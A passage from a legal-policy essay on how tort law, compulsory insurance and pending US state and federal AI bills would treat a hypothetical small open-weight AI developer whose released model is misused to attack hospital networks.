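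They could also argue that if S couldn't afford to test the model properly, it shouldn't have given away the weights. The village doctor in *Small* had to refer patients he wasn't qualified to treat, and S could similarly have kept the model on its own servers, where it could watch for and block attackers. If that would have cost $600,000 in lost business and extra computing but reduced the chance of injury to 0.3%, S was careless not to do it, even though the full testing programme was too expensive. S's experts would reply that the $600,000 leaves out what honest users lose when they can't download and modify the model. If that loss exceeded $400,000, releasing the weights was reasonable under the formula.

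## Can negligence suits make up for the missing statutory duties?

Even if a jury agreed that Company S should have run its $400,000 testing programme, S's victims could still lose on other grounds, or win and collect only a small part of what they are owed.

Suppose an attacker downloads S's open-weight model and uses it to shut down a hospital chain's computers. Of the $200 million in harm, $120 million is ruined equipment and injuries to patients who were treated too late. The other $80 million is income lost by suppliers and nearby businesses that the attack did not hit directly.

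### A criminal stands between S and the victims

S's lawyer will probably start by denying that S had any duty to protect strangers from a criminal. In an article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. That group would include the hospitals and their patients.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is less sure how far the duty extends to misuse. He imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a beginner learns to hack into a crypto wallet, and he doesn't think the developer should be liable just for offering good lessons. Judges already stop some claims of this kind before they reach a jury. They have held, for example, that car dealers needn't check whether their customers have driving licences. But Ramakrishnan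 also rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

S's prospects therefore depend partly on what its model did. If the model only taught the attacker to program, S can compare it to a textbook. That comparison is much weaker if it found the flaw in the hospitals' software and wrote the attack.

RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide for readers without legal training, also treats misuse as an unsettled question. It finds that developers who skip the industry's leading safety practices may greatly increase their exposure to lawsuits (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2024, *AI Liability*).

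If the judge finds a duty, S can still argue that the attacker's crime broke the link between S's carelessness and the injury, but this argument is weak. Under a long-standing Restatement rule, a crime doesn't excuse the defendant if the risk of such a crime is what made its conduct careless. S's tests would have looked for hacking ability, so S can hardly call hacking unforeseeable. The victims don't have to show that S could have predicted this attacker or this hospital chain.

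S also can't argue that the model caused the harm autonomously, because a 2025 California statute bars that defense. It can still blame another person, and *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that tort law has long had ways to divide responsibility among several parties. In California, S could have to pay all of the patients' medical bills and lost wages even if the jury put most of the blame on the attacker. It would owe only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

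### Would the attack have happened without S's model?

The victims must show that the attacker used S's model, that he couldn't have done the same damage without it, and that the testing programme would have stopped him.

Showing that the attacker used the model may be the hardest part. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of each conversation. S has no such record, because the attacker ran his copy on his own computer. If the police arrest him and find the model on his laptop, that may be enough to show he used it. If he is never caught, it will rarely be possible to tell from the malware alone which model wrote it.

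S will also argue that the attacker would have downloaded another model instead. Several capable open-weight models were freely available by late 2026, and the argument is stronger the more ordinary S's model is. This is partly sensible, since releasing a model no better than the free alternatives adds little danger. But if ten developers each carelessly released a similar model, each could argue that the attacker would have used one of the other nine.

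These doubts add up. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the attacker used S's model and an 80% chance that no substitute would have worked. On the earlier figures, the programme would have prevented 62.5% of such injuries. If the three are independent, the chance that S's carelessness made the difference is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 40%

On those figures alone, the victims haven't shown that S's carelessness probably caused the attack.

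Courts sometimes help plaintiffs in this position. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may conclude that the carelessness caused it. Courts have similarly presumed that people would have obeyed a warning they never received. Ramakrishnan expects judges to show AI plaintiffs the same leniency if the evidence of carelessness is strong.

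This could get S's victims past the question of whether the tests would have helped, but it would do less to show that the attacker used S's model. *Zuchowicz* didn't raise a similar problem, because everyone knew which drug the woman had taken.

### Losses that are only financial

Even if S's victims can prove everything, they may not be able to sue for the full $200 million. Negligence law protects people and property much more readily than income. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied this limit to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, ruling that local businesses couldn't recover the profits they lost when thousands of residents temporarily moved away.

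The suppliers and neighbours in the hospital example would face the same obstacle, which leaves $120 million of the harm. Even if the court counted only that $120 million, S would be in breach, because the programme would have cost $400,000 and saved $600,000 (0.5% of $120 million).

The limit matters more when an attack causes no physical damage. If a criminal used S's model to empty bank accounts, the victims might have no negligence claim, however careless S had been. Ramakrishnan describes a similar gap when a developer's carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. He wants courts to recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be torts or crimes if a person did them. No court appears to have adopted this proposal, and the three frontier AI statutes wouldn't compensate these victims either.

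### Missing records

No frontier AI statute requires S to assess its model or keep a record of what it knew. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) says that even leading developers are often highly opaque, and S has fewer reasons than they do to write anything down. Once S expects a lawsuit, it must preserve the evidence it has, but this duty doesn't require it to have created any.

The missing records weaken the victims' case less than it might seem. The victims can prove that S skipped the tests by having its employees compelled to testify. Since the model is open-weight, the victims' experts can also download it and run the tests themselves. If a month's work reveals that the model can attack hospital networks, a jury can infer that S would have found this out too if it had run the tests. People injured by a closed model depend on its developer for the access needed to test it.

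The experts can't recreate what S's staff suspected before the release. That matters for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish especially bad conduct. Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can discourage testing, because a developer that tests and finds a danger creates evidence that it knew, while one that never tests can say it didn't know. He sees a similar problem with open-weight releases. They can be riskier than selling access to a model, but the lack of usage records makes it harder for victims to prove who was responsible.

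Negligence law corrects some of this, because failing to test is evidence of carelessness. A statute requiring the test would correct more, because S would be breaking the law by not testing. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits over AI, but concludes that lawsuits alone are inadequate and calls for regulation that applies before harm occurs.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

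The best-known negligence suit against a smaller AI company faced few of these obstacles. Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbot app, was founded in 2021 by two former Google engineers and raised $193 million in 2023. At $9.99 a month, it would have needed about 4.2 million subscribers to earn $500 million a year from subscriptions, but the app had been downloaded a little over 10 million times from the two main app stores, and most of its features were free.

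Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023. He became attached to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*, and he killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death, unfair trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

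In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all of these claims proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct wasn't outrageous enough. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that she also dismissed the claims against Google's parent company.

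Conway's reasoning on duty would help S's victims. She found it enough that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk they could control, though they argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell. Her reasoning did not depend on the size of the company. S would argue that it lost control once it published the weights, and the victims would reply that it had full control until then.

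Conway also allowed a negligence per se claim based on a Florida statute against simulating sexual activity online in front of children to proceed. She treated the app as a product insofar as the complaint concerned its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas in its conversations. She wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

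All of this was provisional, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. The January 2026 settlement ended the case and four related ones before anyone could find out.

*Garcia* shows that a lawsuit can make a smaller developer settle. But the case had advantages that S's victims would lack. Everyone knew which chatbot Sewell had used, and his messages survived. He had died, so the claim wasn't purely financial. S has no wealthy partner, whereas Garcia could also sue Google, which had provided computing services and later agreed to a $2.7 billion deal with the start-up. Law360 reports that Google's close involvement was one reason the claims against it survived.

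### The judgment-proof problem

Suppose S's victims overcome every obstacle and win. S has $25 million in assets and insurance, about a fifth of the $120 million they can claim. Economists call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it causes. The victims lose most of their compensation, and S has less reason to be careful.

On the earlier figures, the testing programme lowers the chance of a $200 million injury from 0.8% to 0.3%, which saves society $1 million on average. But S loses $25 million at most, however large the injury is. If it had to pay for every injury its model caused, its own expected saving would be

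(0.008 − 0.003) × $25 million = $125,000

The programme costs $400,000. A company that cared only about money would skip it.

Negligence law gives S a somewhat stronger incentive than this, as Ramakrishnan argues, because a careful defendant owes nothing even if an injury happens. If S could be certain that running the programme would protect it in court, it would avoid the whole risk of losing its $25 million:

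0.008 × $25 million = $200,000

That is still only half the cost. The programme would pay for itself only if S had at least $50 million to lose, or $100 million if the victims had only an even chance of proving their case.

These calculations leave out some of S's reasons to be careful. Its founders may care about their reputations and about not hurting people. Investors might also value S at far more than its $25 million in assets and insurance, and they could lose that value in a bankruptcy. But a struggling start-up might have little left to lose, so it would have the weakest financial reason to test.

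### When regulation works better than lawsuits

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better. The table applies them to S.

| Shavell's factor | When it favours regulation | What it implies for S |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The regulator knows more than the company | Unclear |
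| Ability to pay | The company can't pay for the harm it might do | Favours regulation |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims may never sue or prove who hurt them | Favours regulation |
| Administrative cost | Supervising everyone costs less than handling lawsuits | Probably favours liability |

A company usually knows its own product better than the government does, which is a good reason to let it choose its precautions and pay if they fail. But a developer that hasn't tested its model may know little about its dangers. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested many models for hacking ability and might judge S's model better than S's 40 employees. Governments also hold classified information about weapons. A state office with a few specialists, though, may know less than S or the Institute.

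Administrative cost is an argument against regulating small companies. Lawsuits are expensive but happen only after somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the harmless ones. If reviewing one developer cost $50,000 a year, reviewing 200 would cost $10 million, even in a year with no injuries.

S's limited ability to pay damages and its chance of escaping suit both favour regulation over negligence law. A regulator can penalise S before anyone is hurt, and the penalty can be small enough for S to pay. Suppose a statute required the testing programme and set a $1 million penalty for skipping it. S would save money by complying if it thought its chance of being caught was more than 40%.

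Shavell's reasoning is the strongest theoretical challenge to a revenue threshold. It implies that a company with little money needs regulation more than a rich one, because the threat of a lawsuit restrains it less. The three statutes instead put most of their duties on the companies with the most to lose in court.

### Large developers can't pay for a catastrophe either

The best reply is that ability to pay depends on the size of the harm as well as the size of the company. The frontier AI statutes are about catastrophes, and even the largest developers are judgment-proof for the worst of these. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion in damage. That developer could pay for 2.5% of the harm, whereas S could pay for 12.5% of a $200 million injury.

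In Ramakrishnan's example, a basic safety regime costs the developer $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, while a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance. The extra $190 million would prevent $1.8 billion in expected harm. But by choosing the comprehensive regime, the developer would avoid at most a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, which is worth $50 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law would give the developer a significant incentive to choose that regime, but on these numbers the incentive is far too small to justify the extra $190 million.

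Chen et al. reach a related conclusion in an economic model of AI-powered products. They find that liability can handle ordinary losses well, but regulation can do better where the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for.

Legislators can therefore say that they started with the companies most likely to build the most capable models, and that lawsuits wouldn't have restrained those companies enough either. Regulators' limited expertise is another reason to start with only a few companies.

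This reply justifies regulating large developers first. It doesn't show that negligence law is enough for the others, or that revenue is a good measure of ability to pay. A laboratory with $3 billion from investors and no sales can pay more than a company that earns $600 million and spends it all. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), found that combining regulation with liability is generally best, because regulators don't know enough and lawsuits don't deter enough. A modest rule can set a minimum for everyone, while liability gives riskier companies a reason to do more if they can pay damages.

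### Would larger damages help?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He would make lawsuits much more powerful by applying strict liability, so that victims needn't prove carelessness, and by greatly expanding punitive damages.

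His proposal for punitive damages starts from the fact that nobody can collect compensation after a large enough catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil suggests making developers pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. In a simplified version, the extra damages would be

(chance of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ chance of the smaller accident

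Suppose S's release had also created a 0.01% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, which is an expected cost of $10 million. The hospital attack had a 0.8% chance of happening, so a court would add $10 million ÷ 0.008, or $1.25 billion, to the damages for the attack. A company that could pay such an award would have a reason to reduce the catastrophic risk even though the catastrophe never happened.

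S can't pay another $1.25 billion. It already loses everything when it owes $120 million, so the extra debt changes nothing. Strict liability wouldn't help either. It removes the protection that negligence law gives careful defendants, so S's expected saving from the programme would fall from $200,000 to $125,000.

The proposal has other difficulties that apply to large developers too. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages, which generally require malice or recklessness. In the discussion below the original post, he agrees that companies might work hard to prevent the small accidents that trigger the extra damages without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He would therefore set higher damages where preventing the small accident also makes the catastrophe less likely. A post from the Institute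 for Law & AI also gives his caveat that the method works poorly if a catastrophe is likely to come without a smaller accident first.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is a more promising remedy for S, because it brings in an insurer who can pay. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends making insurance compulsory for certain uses of AI. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's own package by 2026 also included insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

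Suppose the law required S to carry $200 million in insurance, and the insurer expected to pay the full amount whenever the injury happened. Before adding its costs and profit, the insurer would charge $1.6 million if S skipped the testing programme and $600,000 if S ran it. S would save $1 million on its premium by spending $400,000 on testing, so its interests would match society's. The state would only need to check that S had a valid policy, which is much cheaper than judging its tests.

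Negligence suits can make up for the missing duties only if insurers can tell a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers have few past claims to learn from, and nobody can confidently distinguish a 0.8% chance of causing harm from a 0.3% chance. If an insurer charged both developers the same premium, it would remove the incentive to be careful. If it refused to cover either, it would in effect ban them from releasing models.

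In 2026 many insurers were moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, whose standard forms much of the industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes one for general liability policies, which companies buy to cover injuries and property damage. By July, a lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some insurers went further and excluded any claim involving the use or development of AI.

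Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the Verisk exclusion is optional, and that cyber policies and policies for technology companies' errors may still pay for some AI losses. But S should check its policies, because if $10 million of its $25 million is a general liability policy and the insurer adds the exclusion, the victims of the hospital attack can collect only $15 million.

A court can't order S to buy insurance before anyone is hurt, so legislators would have to impose the requirement and apply it to companies that the frontier AI statutes currently leave out.

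## Could legislation turn the exemption into immunity?

Legislators could require Company S to buy insurance, but they could also bar the lawsuits it faces now. S can't infer immunity from its exemption under SB 53, though it could rely on a statute that explicitly granted immunity.

The bills of 2025 and 2026 take three approaches. A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Preemption displaces state law with federal law, possibly including state negligence claims. A general duty of care would instead give injured people a claim against careless developers of any size. The table shows where the main proposals stood in early December 2026.

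| Proposal | Effect on lawsuits or state law | Does it apply to Company S? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Would shield frontier developers from suits over the worst harms | No | Not enacted; lapses in January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Early versions gave certified developers a defence | Only if S obtained certification | Reportedly signed in September 2026 |
| Federal RISE Act | Would shield developers when professionals use their products | Yes, but not for the hospital attack | Pending |
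| Great American AI Act | Would have barred state laws on AI development for three years | Yes, though it preserved general law | Discussion draft, replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Would bar some state rules for AI developers | The federal duties don't, but the bar on state rules may | Pending, being rewritten |
| AI LEAD Act | Would create a federal claim over unsafe AI products | Yes | Pending |
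| Senator Blackburn's draft | Would create a duty of care towards users | Apparently | Draft |

Bills pending in Congress lapse on 3 January 2027, when the newly elected Congress takes over, though their sponsors can introduce them again.

### An Illinois shield for the worst harms

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in Illinois in February 2026, and OpenAI supported it. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes the support as a change for a company that had mostly resisted restrictive bills.

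Under Illinois SB 3444, the developer of a frontier model wouldn't be liable for critical harms the model caused, provided that the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). The developer would also have to publish its safety and transparency documents (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). According to BillTrack50, it could satisfy the documentation requirements by agreeing to follow European safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

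This would have removed negligence liability for those harms. A developer can be negligent by failing to look for a serious risk, but it is reckless only if it knows about the risk and ignores it. The shield would therefore have strengthened the incentive that worries Ramakrishnan, because a developer that never tested its model could more easily deny being reckless.

The bill defined critical harms as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. If a covered developer carelessly released a model that caused $900 million in property damage in one of the ways the bill listed, it could owe the full amount, but it would owe nothing if the damage were $1.1 billion.

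S would have had no liability shield in either case. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios* quotes the coverage test, which required more than 10^26 operations or a compute cost above $100 million, and S's training run was below both limits. If S's model had caused the $1.1 billion in damage, the victims could have taken all of S's assets.

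The bill would also have turned S's *expressio unius* argument against S. If legislators had expressly given the largest developers immunity, the same reasoning would suggest that they had denied it to everyone else. But the bill had no revenue test, so a laboratory with few sales could have claimed immunity once it passed either compute threshold.

OpenAI presented SB 3444 as a way to reduce serious risks without a patchwork of state rules. A supporter could add that no company can pay for a true catastrophe, but that is an argument for regulation, and the bill relied mostly on documents that developers wrote themselves.

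Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought the bill was unlikely to pass. In Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), he cites the group's own poll, in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question he describes doesn't mention the bill's conditions, so opposition to this bill is probably lower than 90%.

Senate leaders sent SB 3444 to a committee in February, and it appears to still be there. The General Assembly instead passed SB 315, which has a savings clause and no liability shield.

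### Shields that a smaller developer could use

Early versions of California's SB 813 would instead have had the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer sued over an injury or property damage could have raised the certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff proves every element. Ball had proposed a similar exchange of certification for legal protection in his framework for private governance.

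A company of any size could have sought a certificate. S presumably couldn't have got one without testing its model, so the defence would have helped only careful small developers. On the earlier figures, guaranteed protection from the $200 million claim was worth $200,000 to S. If certification cost more than that, S would have had no financial reason to buy it. A company with $5 billion to lose would have had a much stronger financial incentive to get certified.

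Governor Newsom reportedly signed SB 813 in September 2026, but legislators had amended it by then, and the defence may not have survived those amendments. If it didn't, a certificate is at most evidence of care.

The federal RISE Act has no size limit either. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025 to protect developers when a doctor, lawyer or other learned professional uses their product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish and keep current documents explaining how the product works and where it fails. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

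Suppose a doctor relies on S's model and prescribes the wrong dose. The patient could still sue the doctor, but couldn't sue S if S had published the required documents. This immunity might be valuable to a small company that sells to hospitals or law firms. It wouldn't protect S after the hospital attack, because a criminal attacking computers isn't a professional serving a client.

### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

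Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the draft's main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, whatever the developer's size, so a state could not have ordered S to test its model before release.

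The draft preserved laws of general applicability, which would include ordinary negligence law. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft wouldn't override the state frontier statutes, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* said it could. DLA Piper's reading fits the quoted words better, since those statutes specifically regulate developers.

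A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it in court to strike down state measures, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, also opposed it. Obernolte and Trahan then narrowed the preemption and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had criticised the draft, supported the bill after the change, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

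The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers above 10^26 operations into three tiers:

- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year. It has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months.
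- A very large frontier developer must also pay a federally licensed organisation to check whether its safeguards are adequate. For this tier, the figures are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

The bill's spending test resembles Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, but the bill also has a revenue test. A laboratory like Safe Superintelligence could spend $2 billion and stay out of the large tier because it had sold nothing.

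The bill would shorten the delay for fast-growing companies, because it recalculates both figures every month. The earlier developer, which sells $10 million in January and grows by 20% a month, would have total sales of about $54 million by the end of April. If it had also spent $1 billion, it would join the large tier on 1 May of that year. Under the state statutes, it would not join until January of the third year.

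The bill would also penalise the smaller frontier developers that the state penalties don't cover. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues.

Federal officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would spare companies with harmless models as computing gets cheaper. But officials couldn't cover a dangerous model trained with 3×10^25 operations, even though the bill requires them to aim for thresholds that cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk.

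### Could states still regulate Company S?

Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Rep. Obernolte's office. That description fits the bill's federal duties, but its section on state law uses a much broader definition.

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. An AI developer is anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, unless they only deploy it. The definition has no compute or revenue threshold, so it includes S.

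S might therefore owe no federal duties and also not be subject to state rules on these subjects. Suppose California wanted to require every developer above 10^25 operations to test for misuse, publish the results, pay an outside evaluator and report serious incidents to the state.

The testing rule would probably survive Section 9, which covers disclosure, outside assessment and reporting, but not tests that a company's own staff run and keep private. California could require most of S's $400,000 programme, though perhaps not the $120,000 of work by outside specialists.

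The rules on publishing results and outside evaluation are harder to classify. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier developer's frontier model. S has no frontier model, so under that definition its model poses no catastrophic risk, and California could regulate what S discloses about it. S would answer that section 9 refers throughout to "an AI model", not a frontier model, and that Congress wouldn't have defined developers so broadly for no reason. California has the better argument because courts normally follow a statute's own definitions, but a judge could reasonably disagree.

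S would have a stronger case against the incident rule. The incident reporting clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and that phrase doesn't depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

The word "new" is also unclear. It might protect state laws already in force when Congress acts. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, all of which governors had signed by then. A court might give that summary little weight if it found the text clear.

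The timing creates another gap, because the bar on state rules has no delayed start, while large developers wouldn't need a federal framework or audit until at least a year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill unchanged, California might have to stop enforcing its framework requirement long before the federal one began. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements are ready.

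### Would a negligence claim count as an obligation?

If a jury orders S to pay for skipping its tests, S could argue that the state has imposed a new obligation on an AI developer. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

In 1996 a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst while a doctor was using it to treat Charles Riegel's blocked artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure on its label. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued Medtronic in New York for negligence and other torts. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter after a detailed review. A federal statute prohibited states from setting any safety "requirement" for a medical device that differed from or added to the federal ones.

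The Court ruled 8–1 for Medtronic. It held that "requirement" ordinarily includes common-law duties, because a jury verdict can make a manufacturer change its product just as a regulation can. The duty of care counted as a requirement even though it applied to all products, not just medical devices. States could still provide damages for breaches of duties that matched the federal ones.

Section 9(b) covers any state "law, regulation, order, or other requirement", and S's lawyer would cite *Riegel* to argue that "requirement" includes common-law duties. The boating statute in *Sprietsma*, by contrast, displaced only a state "law or regulation", which the Court read as excluding the common law. S could also point out that the medical device statute in *Riegel* displaced state requirements only where a federal requirement applied. Section 9(b) has no such condition, so S could invoke it even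 though it owes no federal duties.

S would probably still lose. The bill preserves "generally applicable laws" that don't target AI developers, and Section 1714 of California's Civil Code applies to everyone. The medical device statute had no such clause to save the Riegels' claims. California's duty of care also isn't new, since it dates from 1872. The victims' main complaint is that S skipped its own tests and released a dangerous model, which isn't a complaint about disclosure, audits or reporting.

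The victims would have a weaker case if they argued that S should have published its results or hired an auditor, because those claims concern the subjects in section 9. The clause for general laws should still protect those claims, though. A rule that courts created specially for AI developers would be more vulnerable. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty about releasing AI agents might target AI developers in a way that ordinary negligence law doesn't.

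If federal law displaced SB 53, large developers might gain more than S, because people they injured couldn't use a breach of SB 53 to establish negligence per se. Those people would have to rely on the federal duties instead, and courts would have to decide whether Congress had meant those duties to set the standard of care.

The bill's one express immunity protects the licensed organisations that check very large developers. After a catastrophe, victims could sue such an organisation only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill gives developers no comparable express protection. Since the sponsors knew how to write an immunity clause, this is further evidence that section 9 isn't one.

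### Trahan's change to a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she hadn't released the full text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she may advance the bill without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, effective in January.

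A federal floor would largely remove the danger that S could avoid both federal and state rules. If federal law required nothing of S, a California law requiring it to publish its test results would presumably be more protective and so remain in force.

Courts might still find the existing statutes difficult to compare. SB 53 normally allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act allows 72 hours. But SB 53 also gives some employees a right to sue over retaliation, a subject section 9 doesn't cover. If courts compared the laws one provision at a time, the 72-hour deadline would replace the 15-day one and the employee protections would remain. If they compared whole statutes, someone would have to decide which was more protective overall.

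Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wants one national standard. At a panel on 1 December, he argued that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That may be true of rules on chatbots or age checks, but it's a poor argument for displacing the frontier statutes, whose main duties don't apply to smaller businesses.

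The association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and predates the FRONTIER Act. Preempting a few statutes that bind perhaps a dozen companies would have a much smaller effect.

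Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, would let Congress handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposes broad preemption. His frontier AI bill, which used the same two thresholds as California's, died in Utah's Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". At the panel he criticised a three-year bar on state laws, which was in the June draft, because AI changes so fast. The FRONTIER Act as introduced has a narrower bar with no expiry date, so it could last longer.

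Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accepts that federal law could bring consistency. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal limit on state protections and is drafting his own bill to set a minimum that states could exceed (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

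Attempts at broader preemption have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order can't repeal a state's negligence law.

### Federal duties with no size limit

Some federal proposals would make lawsuits easier. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes a plan by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that would preempt state laws, protect children and creators, and give AI developers a duty to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. That duty doesn't appear to depend on revenue or compute, so S would owe it too. But the patients in the hospital attack never used S's model, so a duty owed only to users wouldn't help them.

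News outlets reported on another Senate draft with a duty of care in September 2026. How much it would help S's victims would depend on whether it protects people who aren't users and lets them sue without waiting for a government lawyer.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would go further by treating AI systems as products and letting injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. A developer could be liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing its system or warning about its dangers, for breaking an express promise about it, or for selling a defective and unreasonably dangerous product.

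The bill has no revenue or compute threshold. Size matters only as it does in negligence law, in deciding what care was reasonable. States could keep or pass stronger protections.

For people injured in California, much of this would repeat what negligence law already offers. It could matter more in New York, where S's lawyer would use *Hamilton v. Beretta* to deny that S owed strangers any duty. A federal claim could help the victims avoid that defense, if courts read the bill as protecting people hurt by someone else's misuse. The bill also counts financial injury as harm, so suppliers and nearby businesses might be able to claim some of the $80 million that negligence law would probably deny them, though S would still have only $25 million to pay everyone.
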